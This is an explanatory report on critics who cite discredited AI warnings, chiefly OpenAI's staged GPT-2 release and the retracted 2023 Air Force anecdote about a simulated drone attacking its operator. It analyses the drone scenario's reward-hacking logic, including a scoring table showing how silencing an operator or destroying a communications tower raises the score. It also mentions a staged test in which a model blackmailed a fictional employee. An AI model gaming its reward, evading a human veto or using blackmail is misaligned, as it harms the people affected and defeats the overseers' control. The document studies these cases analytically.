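# Debunked AI safety stories as evidence that AI risk is exaggerated

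## Who cites discredited AI warnings, and what they conclude

Public warnings about AI describe serious harms ranging from misuse by criminals to human extinction. Some of the best-known warnings have fared badly, and critics cite these "debunked stories" as evidence that people exaggerate the risks of AI. In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then published it later that year. In 2023, a US Air Force colonel described a drone that had killed its own operator, but no drone had done this.

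Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-time critic of language models, made a typical use of the GPT-2 story in mid-2026. In April of that year, Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, had withheld its new model Claude Mythos from the general public as too dangerous to release. About two months later, it began selling a version with added guardrails. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus pointed out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who all later moved to Anthropic, had co-written OpenAI's 2019 announcement of GPT-2. He thinks they have repeated the same pattern of "Scare, hype, release" for seven years.

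Marcus's post combines the two arguments that critics base on debunked stories, both of which conclude that people should discount present AI warnings. The track-record argument is that past warnings proved wrong, and the motive argument is that those who warn gain from being believed. Marcus makes the motive argument by pointing out that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after the Mythos announcement.

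Critics differ widely in how much history they count as evidence. Marcus counts earlier warnings by the same few people. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026), the political scientist John Mueller counts failed forecasts of catastrophe in general, including a British prime minister's prediction after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilization. Marc Hyden goes further still and begins with the Mayan calendar in *Is AI doomsday another bust?*, an op-ed from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

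### The critics and their conclusions

Most of this criticism appears in newsletters, opinion columns and podcasts. According to the philosophical analysis *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), hardly any scholarly publications develop the case systematically. Critics who find AI risk claims exaggerated, usually the catastrophic ones, are often called skeptics, though few of them think AI is harmless. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey hostile to both positions, separates "denialism", which dismisses the danger, from "skepticism", which accepts some danger but doubts its extent. Nearly everyone discussed below is a skeptic in this sense, but they disagree about what follows from their doubt.

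One group concludes that AI is weak. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just quit Anthropic, warned in the *Wall Street Journal* that the AI labs were racing to build systems they would be unable to control. The newsletter writer Ed Zitron (2026) replied in *AI Is Already In Dangerous Hands* that AI "can't really do the things he's talking about" and described it as "poorly-programmed cloud software" on the servers of very large companies. He compared Coxon's warning to an essay by Matt Shumer that had spread through the news media in February, which Zitron considers close to fiction. Marcus made a milder argument in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He wrote that Mythos was an incremental improvement on recent models, and that models anyone can download could already do a fair amount of what it did. He still thought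 the demonstration showed a need for better regulation.

Critics who focus on present harms object that the warnings draw attention away from those harms. Karl Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, calls the press's interest in doomsday a misdirection from something he considers much deadlier, the collapse of the regulators who are supposed to protect the public. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna devoted a podcast episode, Bender and Hanna (2026), *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, to Senator Bernie Sanders's panel on AI's existential threat, and treated the panel as a stage in Sanders's "descent into doomerism". Zitron also complains that Coxon never mentioned the suicides and shootings in which Zitron considers ChatGPT complicit, or the gas turbines that power a data center and pollute the air in Black neighborhoods.

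In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Marcus accepts that AI is already doing harm and that many risks are real, but argues that a constant focus on the end of the world has made matters worse. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he says "unrealistic melodrama" pushes aside problems such as cybercrime, misinformation and deepfake pornography. For writers like Marcus, a debunked story is a reason to shift attention and regulatory effort to other harms.

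Accelerationists draw the opposite lesson about regulation and want companies to develop AI faster and under fewer restrictions, usually because they think it is powerful and beneficial. In 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen published a 7,000-word manifesto, "Why AI Will Save the World". He meant it to answer what he called a "hysterical freakout" among politicians in Washington, as Rachel Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the…*.

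Some officials in the Trump administration took up the same theme. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety", and suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush their future competitors. That October David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, wrote in a post that Anthropic had a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Bryan Pietsch (2025) reported the post in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means bending the rules of an industry to suit a firm inside it. In August 2026 Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive wanted a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers. Jeremy Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that plenty of industries thrive under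 safety regulation. In these remarks, Vance and Sacks relied on the motive argument and on a belief, common among Trump officials at the time, that people were overstating what AI could do, rather than on a particular debunked story. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* adds that a new frontier model later led officials to reconsider.

The belief that AI is a weak product with good publicity conflicts with Andreessen's belief that AI is about to save the world. Skeptics and accelerationists disagree about something as basic as how capable these systems are, yet they cite the same stories. A skeptic can take the release of GPT-2 as proof that the model was never strong enough to do damage, while an accelerationist can take it as proof that the public absorbs a powerful tool without disaster. Both conclude that the next warning can be ignored, but evidence that would support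 one reading would undercut the other. If later models turn out to be very capable, the skeptic will have lost the reason for staying calm, but the accelerationist will still have one unless those models cause a disaster.

Some opponents of regulation doubt that AI will become very powerful. A writer in City Journal is skeptical of AI "safetyists" and their push for new rules, arguing that every major research field, from antibiotics to railroads, has eventually reached diminishing returns. This argument supports the accelerationists' policy but relies on the skeptics' premise that AI has limits.

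The camps also favor different versions of the motive argument. Scott Alexander, who defends AI safety research, lists three in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) and rejects them all. The first is that companies talk up the danger to advertise the product, since software that could kill everyone should be able to handle a business's paperwork. This version suits people who think the product is weak. The second is that talk of extinction distracts from plagiarism or water use, a charge that comes naturally to critics of present harms. Vance and Sacks prefer the third version, regulatory capture.

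### Criti-hype and technopanic

Two words recur in these disputes, and each carries a theory of what is wrong with AI warnings.

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the term "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating products whose makers promise what the software cannot deliver, defines it as criticism that "both needs and feeds the hype" around its target. One of the paper's examples is emotion AI, software that companies sell as able to read people's feelings. A campaigner who warns that emotion AI will manipulate whole populations has accepted the sales claim. Employers and police forces then hear from both critic and seller that the product works, which gives them another reason to use it on people the campaign did nothing to protect. The paper favors the approach advocates took with the European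 Union's AI Act. Early drafts focused on mass emotional manipulation, and the advocates brought the discussion back to harms that emotion AI was already causing.

Vinsel's charge is therefore about the effect of a criticism, and the critic may be sincere and have nothing to sell. The charge also does not apply to many warnings, such as the warning that a hiring tool may harm applicants precisely because it cannot do what its maker claims. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode with Vinsel, applied the word to AI doom and shifted the emphasis toward people who issue warnings while "selling something".

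Ioan Marc Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the campaign group Pull the Plug, completes the shift in the meaning of "criti-hype" by defining it as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". This definition makes the critic and the seller the same person, so the term becomes another name for the motive argument. Many writers make that argument without using the term. Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that extinction warnings can also advertise the technology's extraordinary power. Mathew Ingram, in *Anthropic’s new Mythos model*, likens the companies to a boy who cries wolf while selling shares in "Wolf Inc." Jones wants tighter regulation and takes seriously the possibility that a rogue AI could build bioweapons or attack infrastructure, but he objects that inflated predictions make those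 dangers harder to believe.

A critic can also reject the idea that the warnings are a sales trick and still find them unpersuasive. David Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, is convinced that the insiders who give these warnings are sincere. He attributes their belief to the Rationalist community, an intellectual movement that he says includes nearly all AI safety researchers, and sees no reason for outsiders to share it.

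Opponents of strict AI regulation use the term "technopanic". In a 2013 law review article, the policy analyst Adam Thierer used it to describe "intense public, political, and academic responses" to new media or technologies. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, a primer for policymakers, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) applied it to the alarm that followed the release of ChatGPT. They trace that alarm from a Google engineer's claim in June 2022 that a chatbot was sentient, through a *New York Times* columnist's unsettling conversation with Microsoft's Bing in February 2023, to the open letters on extinction that spring. They argue that frightening rhetoric leads policymakers to adopt strict rules, which "chill or cancel beneficial innovation". Thierer made this case at a House Judiciary hearing in 2025, urging Congress to keep "European-style regulation" out of the United States.

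Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors say outright that labeling a reaction a panic does not make the technology harmless, and that algorithmic systems can pose real threats. This concession matters because an intense response may be correct. Their list of signs of panic is less careful. It includes calls for sweeping regulation alongside religious language and allusions to *The Terminator*. Anyone who proposes strong rules therefore shows a sign of panic, whatever their reasons, even though the two sides disagree about whether such rules are justified.

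### What "debunked" covers

Critics apply the word "debunked" to at least four kinds of story, and these differ in what they can prove.

- A report of an event that never happened, such as the drone that killed its operator. It counts against the people who told and repeated it. It is no evidence about how AI systems behave, in either direction, because no system did anything.
- A precaution that someone later lifted. OpenAI called its handling of GPT-2 "an experiment in responsible disclosure", in a passage that Naoki Shibuya (2022) quotes in *GPT-2*. People take precautions against harms they are unsure of, so lifting one does not by itself show that the harm was imaginary or the caution foolish.
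- A real experiment whose meaning is in dispute, such as the test in which an Anthropic model blackmailed a fictional employee. The behavior did occur. What critics can refute is a retelling that leaves out how the researchers set it up.
- A published figure that its author withdrew. The journalist Karen Hao corrected a water-use number in her book *Empire of AI* that was off by a factor of 4,500. The correction disposes of the number and of any conclusion that depended on it, and leaves other evidence about data centers where it was.

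The last two examples both appear under the heading "Debunking the Falsehoods" in *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt's (2026) review of a documentary about AI. The blackmail test bears on whether people could lose control of an AI system, while the water figure bears on the local harms of data centers. The film presents Hao as one of its voices on AI ethics, not as one of those who predict extinction. Critics of present harms who dismiss doomsday stories may therefore find that someone else has listed one of their own claims as debunked.

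## The drone that was said to kill its operator

A false report such as the drone story can be checked immediately, unlike a forecast. Either a simulated drone attacked its simulated operator or it did not. Only one man had said that it did, and he retracted the claim about a day after the press picked up the story.

### From a London conference to a correction

The Royal Aeronautical Society held a summit on the future of air combat at its London headquarters on 23 and 24 May 2023. One of the nearly 70 speakers was Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, who also commanded a flight-test group at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Two of the society's editors, Robinson and Bridgewater, covered his talk near the end of their very long article, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, under the heading "AI – is Skynet here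 already?" Skynet is the military computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

By their account, Hamilton described a test in which a drone had to find surface-to-air missile sites and destroy them if a human operator approved. "We were training it in simulation," they quoted him as saying. When the operator refused permission to fire, the drone "killed the operator because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective". The trainers then took points away for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders. Hamilton concluded that nobody should discuss AI without discussing ethics.

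The story began to spread widely on Thursday 1 June. The software developer Willison (2023) quoted the passage on his blog that day, and in the evening Vice ran the headline "AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, 'Kills' Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test". The article drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours, according to a fact check by the British broadcaster Channel 4. Vice had put "Kills" in quotation marks, but Fox News left them out and wrote that a "drone simulation kills operator before being told it is bad". Channel 4 pointed out that nobody had suggested a real person died, but a reader who saw only a headline could easily have thought so.

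Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek denied the story almost at once, saying that the service had run no such simulation and that the colonel's comments "were taken out of context and were meant to be anecdotal". Navy Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) dates her statement to 2 June. On the same day, the society added a note to its article reporting that Hamilton now said he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military.

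These two explanations do not quite match. Stefanek blamed missing context, but "we were training it in simulation" would not describe a hypothetical in any context. Hamilton's explanation, that he misspoke, fits the quotation better. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) could not establish who devised the thought experiment.

Some early doubt about the denial was reasonable. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was…* noted that press officers at headquarters might not know about an obscure virtual test at Eglin. But Hamilton would have known, and his withdrawal removed most of that doubt. On 5 June, Tuquero (2023) rated the claim False for PolitiFact in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed…*.

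Hamilton withdrew only part of what he had said. He told the society, "We've never run that experiment," but added that the Air Force would not need to "in order to realize that this is a plausible outcome". Fact checkers could settle whether the simulation had happened, but the plausibility of the outcome depends on how such a system learns and what its designers allow it to do.

### Why the operator became an obstacle

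Hamilton said the drone earned points and had its behavior "reinforced" in training, which fits reinforcement learning. In this method, software tries actions, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The drone in his story earned points for destroying missile sites and none for respecting a veto, so each veto reduced the points it could earn.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are ten sites worth one point each, and the operator would veto four of them. Suppose also that if the drone attacks the operator or the tower, it does so before the operator has ruled on any site.

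| What the drone does | Points for sites only | 20 points off for killing the operator | Same penalty, and no strike without a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys every veto | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Kills the operator first | 10 | −10 | −20 |
| Destroys the tower first | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Under the first scoring rule, the drone scores lower by obeying the operator than by killing the operator or destroying the communication tower. Adding a penalty for killing the operator doesn't protect the tower, because the drone is still rewarded for silencing the operator. The reasoning in this part of Hamilton's story is sound. If a designer forbids bad actions one at a time, the system may switch to another bad action that hasn't been forbidden.

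The last column depends on a detail that the published account leaves unclear. Cutting the link helps the drone score only if it may fire without a reply. If every strike needs a "yes", a drone that cuts off its operator can no longer score. Robinson and Bridgewater wrote that the human gave the final "go/no go", which sounds like a rule requiring approval. Under that rule, the drone in the story should have had no reason to attack the tower.

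The War Zone noticed the same gap before the correction. It asked whether someone had allowed the software to rewrite its own limits, if it needed human input before any lethal strike. It also asked why the designers would deduct points for attacking friendly forces when they could have blocked such attacks, for instance with geofencing, which bars a machine from acting inside set boundaries. Steve Wright, a professor of aerospace engineering, described another safeguard in BBC's *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test*. He said designers of aircraft control systems add a second computer, programmed by older methods, that can "pull the plug" when the first does something strange.

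The arithmetic still holds despite these safeguards, but a badly chosen score alone would not be enough to kill an operator. The designers would have to make several other mistakes as well. The simulation would also have to let missiles hit the operator and the tower, because software that learns by trial and error cannot learn to do something it could never try in training.

### What real cases of specification gaming support

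Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is a well-known fault in which an AI system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not want. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who has written several books on military AI, gave a favorite example in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled…*. A program learning to play Tetris was not very good, but it found that it could avoid ever losing by pausing just before the last brick fell.

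The writer Cory Doctorow gives a household example. Someone programmed a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to minimize the collisions detected by a sensor on its front. It started driving backwards, battering the furniture and itself while the sensor recorded almost no collisions.

Both examples support the first step in Hamilton's reasoning, that a learning system may exploit any gap its designers leave between the score and the goal. They give much less support to the rest, because the designers did not close one gap and then see the system find another, and neither machine acted against a person who was trying to stop it. A pause button is also far easier to discover by chance than the link between an operator, a radio tower and a veto.

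Scharre made a similar distinction. He told DefenseScoop that learning agents often do surprising things, but rarely because of an agent "having some higher-level understanding and then turning on its controller". More often, the agent has taken its directions literally or found a hack in its reward system. This casts doubt on Hamilton's account, in which the system "started realizing" what the operator was doing, but less on the points problem, which doesn't require the drone to realize anything or be hostile. If attacking the operator raises the score and training allows the attack, the drone can learn to do it, just as the Tetris program learned to pause.

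Scharre was speaking in 2023 about agents of this kind. Since then, language models in staged tests have behaved in ways that look more like turning on someone, as in the disputed blackmail test of an Anthropic model. The evidence from that test doesn't depend on Hamilton's drone story.

Experts who accepted the correction still disagreed about Hamilton's remaining claim that the scenario was plausible. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop, "I don't think it could have happened the way it was described." He expected the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons to catch anything like it. Both could be right, since Hamilton may have been talking about what a learning system might do under a bad scoring rule, and Shanahan about what the military would let into service.

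In Forever Wars' *The Three Laws of Robotics Will Be Violated Like All Other Laws*, national security journalist Spencer Ackerman argued that the Air Force's denial missed the point, because the officer in charge of testing still thought the outcome plausible. Pentagon policy keeps a human "in the loop" on decisions to use lethal force, and Ackerman called this "window dressing if the machine can push the human out of the loop". His criticism is correct for a drone that may fire when its operator doesn't respond, but much weaker for one that needs approval for each strike. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that had just revised the policy, told DefenseScoop that the same thought experiment showed the department thinking through safety problems before even a simulation, and that it should increase public confidence. But thinking through these problems doesn't show that the department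 has solved them.

### The false version after the correction

The corrections came quickly, and several were thorough. Business Insider gave its story a new headline, *Air Force colonel backtracks over his warning about how AI could go…* (2023), and added a dated correction notice. Willison added an update to his blog post. Later that year, in a story on military AI for the news site The War Horse, Stratton and Kehrt reported that the Air Force had never run the scenario and that Hamilton still thought it plausible.

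Other outlets kept the false version in their headlines. *AI controlled military drone 'kills' its human operator in simulation test* (Harker, 2023), published on the entertainment site LADbible on 2 June, put the denial in the line below the headline. Tom's Hardware kept the headline *US Military Drone AI Simulation Reportedly Turned on Its Human Operator* above text explaining that the simulation never happened. In an Instagram video posted on 2 June, a speaker presented the story as fact and warned that the drone "had a mind of its own". Meta's system for spotting misinformation flagged the video, which prompted Tuquero's check. At least one saved copy of the society's article, on the reading service Readwise, still has no correction.

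A few people were not sure they believed the correction. Gizmodo's *The Killer AI That Wasn't* bluntly called the story false, then toyed with the idea that the test had happened and the government was hiding it. The writer admitted there was no evidence for this, and added, "But the thought is there."

Shanahan thought that the retractions had helped but that "the damage was done". He thought the story had confirmed the worst fears of people who already distrusted the military's use of AI, and that they responded to the retraction by telling themselves it could have happened anyway. He wanted the Air Force to sit Hamilton down with 20 defense reporters and explain how it tests these systems. DefenseScoop asked to interview Hamilton and received a short written statement instead. Shanahan knows the field, but this was his judgment, and he offered no data on what the public believed. This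 report later covers research on how corrections affect belief.

Hamilton's remark that the outcome was plausible also makes the story harder to use as a debunking. Someone who concludes that it could have happened may have understood the correction. The clear mistake is to keep saying that it happened.

### Doctorow's business model

Doctorow made the best-developed skeptical use of the episode in *Ayyyyyy Eyeeeee*, an essay published on Pluralistic on 4 June, two days after the correction. He calls the story a lie and says Hamilton told it because "it's got a business-model."

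Doctorow concedes that it would be odd for Hamilton to invent this story. Taken at face value, it is about reward hacking and makes a good argument against autonomous weapons, which would suggest closing Hamilton's own department. Doctorow's explanation is that a dangerous weapon is also a powerful one. A drone that can work out which human is blocking its mission must be very smart, and a buyer may hope to keep the intelligence and remove the fault. He applies the term "criti-hype", meaning criticism that repeats a seller's boast.

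He then argues that the AI industry benefits when people worry that AI is too powerful rather than that it works badly. If people thought AI was too unreliable to fly drones or decide who gets bail, the companies would lose their most valuable markets. Fear of its power protects their valuations and makes today's faults look like early problems that will be fixed. Fear of extinction, he says, also allows the companies to ask for licensing rules that shut out open-source competitors, and it keeps Congress busy while discriminatory hiring and workplace spying continue.

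Parts of this may describe AI companies, but it is a weak explanation of why Hamilton spoke. He had no product to sell. According to his IDGA speaker's biography, *Colonel Tucker “Cinco” Hamilton*, his group at Eglin tested munitions and aircraft for the Air Force. A tester's job is to find faults before a weapon enters service. He also made remarks about AI that would not help anyone sell a drone on its intelligence. In the same London talk he warned that AI is easy to trick and deceive, and in an interview the year before he had called it "very brittle".

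Hamilton did have an institutional interest, which Doctorow does not mention. He was directly involved in Project Venom, which would put autonomous flying software into six F-16s. The Air Force planned to spend roughly $120 million on the project over five years. According to Navy Times, its budget request included nearly $50 million for the first year and 118 staff positions at Eglin. A frightening anecdote about untested AI could help justify funding for tests. But this would be a motive to stress the technology's unreliability, while Doctorow's argument depends on a motive to stress its power. There is also no sign that Hamilton had the budget in mind.

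The Air Force did not act as if it benefited from the story either, since it denied it almost immediately. In October Hamilton appeared on Behind the Wings, an aviation museum's podcast. According to the museum's summary, his first point was that a "Hollywood Bias" makes AI seem scarier than it is, and that AI is only software and math working within rules humans set. By then he had good reason to sound reassuring, so his remarks from before the scandal are better evidence of what he thought.

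Doctorow's argument is stronger as an explanation of why the story appealed to people and who stood to benefit, but he names no AI company that spread it. His Roomba example also fits poorly with the charge. If the drone story is about reward hacking, it describes a machine that fails because people gave it a bad objective, which is close to his view of what is wrong with AI.

Two other columnists gave the episode a smaller role. Olson (2023) opened her 6 June Bloomberg column, *Let's All Calm Down About AI's 'Extinction Risk'*, with the drone, then argued that talk of extinction makes AI products more attractive and distracts from rules that would force companies to be more open about their systems. Her argument did not depend on the drone story, because she drew her evidence from other cases, such as the early days of the AI lab DeepMind, whose founders spoke openly to investors about existential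 risk and got their money. She also said that she had "no issue" with the scientists who work on aligning AI with human values. A columnist at dot.LA, a Los Angeles technology site, thought Hamilton's explanation sounded "a lot like 'I made it all up'" and immediately went on to criticize "AI doomerism".

Doctorow and Olson both wrote within a week of the correction. Since then, critics seem to have cited the drone story far less often than GPT-2, which Marcus was still using against Anthropic in 2026. The drone story is less useful to them because Hamilton did not work for an AI company, so his mistake cannot be part of a pattern of conduct by OpenAI or Anthropic. He had also made no prediction that later proved wrong. With GPT-2, critics can point to a company that warned about its own product and then released it.

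## What OpenAI said and did about GPT-2

OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model in February 2019 as a precaution and released it that November. Critics infer from the release that there had been nothing to fear.

Lifting a precaution does not show that the alarm was false. People may lift one because they discover that the danger was never real, and only in that case was the alarm false. They may also have used the time to prepare for the danger, found that the precaution no longer works because others can now do the same thing, or decided that the benefits are worth the risk.

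A decision to delay can be sensible even if the alarm turns out to be false. Suppose, for illustration, that a delay gives up 2 units of benefit and has a 5% chance of preventing 100 units of harm. It prevents 5 units of harm on average, so it is worthwhile, but 19 times out of 20 it will prevent nothing and look foolish afterwards. To show that such a delay was a mistake, a critic has to show that the people responsible had no good grounds for their estimate of the risk, that the delay gave up more benefit than they thought, or that it could not have prevented the harm. OpenAI's critics made all three arguments in 2019.

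### The announcement and the headlines

GPT-2 was a program trained on the text of 8 million web pages to predict the next word. Given a sentence or two, it could continue in the same style, sometimes coherently for a page or more. OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, and said it was holding back the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". OpenAI could imagine people using such systems to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money).

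OpenAI acknowledged the model's weaknesses. Getting a good sample took a few tries. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half the attempts were reasonable, and the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI also called the decision an experiment and wrote, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could reproduce the work, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and give the field time for discussion. It promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months, but set no date for releasing the model.

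The phrase "too dangerous to release" does not appear in the announcement. It seems to have come from a Guardian headline that day, which Slashdot reposted as *New AI Fake Text Generator May Be Too Dangerous To Release*, without the Guardian's closing words, "say creators". The next day, 15 February, the Independent published Cockburn (2019), *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, without the "may be". The journalism site Nieman Lab put the phrase in quotation marks that day in *A new AI fake-news generator may be “too dangerous to release”* (2019), and some readers will have taken it for OpenAI's own words. The World Economic Forum republished an article from the science site Futurism, Robitzski (2019), *Scientists have made an AI that they think is too dangerous to release*.

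The attribution was firmer by November, when OpenAI released the full model. The Verge treated the phrase as something OpenAI had said, in a headline preserved in Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Published the Text-Generating AI it Said Was Too Dangerous To Share*. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called the original headline "overwrought".

The phrase "too dangerous to release" in headlines was a natural summary of a lab's refusal to publish a model because people might misuse it. But it leaves out OpenAI's doubts and its promise to reconsider, and it makes a tentative decision sound final. OpenAI's representatives also said they were worried about text generators in general rather than GPT-2 in particular, according to The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator?*. OpenAI cannot entirely reject the phrase on that basis, because it published a small version of GPT-2 and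 withheld the large one, and in May it wrote that the large one carried a substantially higher risk of misuse.

People later attributed the phrase to Dario Amodei, one of the announcement's seven authors. According to his website, Amodei led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 as OpenAI's vice president of research. Critics revived the episode over Claude Mythos in 2026 because he now runs Anthropic. Amodei shares responsibility for the 2019 decision, but the phrase is a newspaper's wording and does not appear in the announcement.

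### Nine months of staged release

In May 2019 OpenAI said it would publish GPT-2 by "staged release", which means releasing smaller versions of a model first so that people can study their effects before larger ones are released. The table gives sizes in parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. OpenAI originally gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million and later revised these figures.

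| 2019 | Version released | Share of full size | What OpenAI published or shared alongside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes, for research on detection |
| August | 774 million | 50% | A report on the release and a model legal agreement for sharing models with researchers |
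| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), a technical report on the process, described staged release as OpenAI's choice from February onward. That account simplifies what happened, because the February announcement contained no plan for further steps, and MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described the May announcement as a change of stance. OpenAI did, however, use the following months to test its fears, with help from four universities and research institutes.

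Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University tested whether readers found GPT-2's writing credible. They gave it the opening of a real *New York Times* article, had it write the rest, and picked the most readable three or four of 20 attempts. About 66% of readers found the text from the 355-million-parameter version credible, compared with about 75% for the two larger versions. In one group that OpenAI reported in August, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible and 83% found the real ones credible. OpenAI said results like these made it more cautious about releasing language models.

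Hand-picked samples show a model at its best, so the Cornell researchers ran a second study with an automated process, closer to how a spammer would work. Readers gave the 355-million version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. In its November announcement, OpenAI said the small gain from the 774-million version to the full model, 0.19 points, made it more inclined to release the full model. This is a good reason to release it once the 774-million version is public. It doesn't show that either version was harmless, because the gap would also be small if both were equally useful to a propagandist.

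OpenAI built a program that recognized the full model's text with about 95% accuracy, but thought this too low to rely on. Suppose one in 100 comments on a website is machine-written and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds of comment. Out of 10,000 comments, it would catch 95 of the 100 fakes but also flag 495 of the 9,900 real ones, so more than four in five of the comments it flagged would be real. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. The detector was also less accurate on short texts, passing 90% only at about 70 words, which is longer than many social media posts.

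A center on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested one of the feared misuses. Its researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, or trained it further, on four collections of extremist texts: white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist. These models could write propaganda for each ideology. An existing detector, GROVER, missed most of this text but almost never flagged human writing as machine-generated. The researchers concluded that even if it flagged only 1% or 2% of an account's posts, an expert would have reason to suspect a machine.

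These experiments showed that people could misuse GPT-2. To see whether anyone was doing so, OpenAI monitored public forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organizing hate movements. It found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, documentation or instances of misuse. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and the people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and her co-authors attributed their interest to press coverage of the launch, so the publicity around OpenAI's warning may have alerted would-be abusers to the model.

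In November OpenAI said its monitoring had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It said this on the day it released the full model, so the finding covers only the smaller versions and other groups' copies. Solaiman and colleagues also acknowledged that little can be learned from public forums about governments and skilled criminals. They publicly softened one earlier claim, writing that threats from less skilled actors were "not as immediate as we previously thought", though few critics quote this.

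By then, withholding the full model was also becoming less effective as a precaution. OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Solaiman and her co-authors wrote that secrecy was no longer a workable strategy, since motivated people could reproduce the model. They also pointed to useful applications, such as programs that complete computer code or correct grammar. OpenAI therefore had reasons to release the full model besides the danger being smaller than it had feared.

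### What critics and defenders argued in 2019

Many specialists suspected a publicity stunt from the start. A day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, wrote that academic language researchers were largely negative (Howard 2019, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*). They thought GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to generate hype. OpenAI had given some journalists access to the full model before the announcement, but Matt Gardner, a researcher quoted in The Next Web, knew of no fellow researcher who had seen it. He concluded that OpenAI had blown the story up on purpose.

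OpenAI clearly wanted attention, since it said it hoped to start a debate about what researchers should publish. Giving the press an early look at a model that other scientists could not examine was a poor way to start that debate. Still, its stated fears may have been sincere. A lab interested only in hype would have had little reason to publish the model's failures or spend months on detection research.

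The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, took no position on whether withholding the model was right. It mainly objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without providing evidence. OpenAI had published only a list of bullet points on the risks, which outsiders could not check without the model. The EFF also rejected the term "responsible disclosure", which in computer security means keeping a flaw secret until the software's maker has fixed it. Nobody could issue a fix for believable fake news, and OpenAI had given no date for publishing.

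The strongest criticism of the February announcement was that OpenAI did not yet have studies to support its estimate of the risk. It carried out or commissioned them afterwards. The EFF had asked OpenAI to give academics access to the full model, and OpenAI partly met this demand from May by sharing the model with selected partners under legal agreements.

The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, published two opposing essays on whether secrecy would help. Hugh Zhang, one of the magazine's editors, argued for release in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. He argued that restricting access is the only protection against a bomb, but that a deceptive technology loses most of its power once everyone knows about it. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because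 few people knew that photographs could be altered. Photoshop gave everyone the same ability, and society survived because people learned to doubt pictures.

Zhang also argued that GPT-2 was not good enough to be dangerous. In OpenAI's showpiece sample, about a herd of unicorns, the animals seemed to have one horn in one sentence and four in the next. He later softened part of this argument after one of GPT-2's creators pointed out that he had linked to the wrong page of unselected samples. His correction said that the right ones were much closer in quality to the hand-picked stories.

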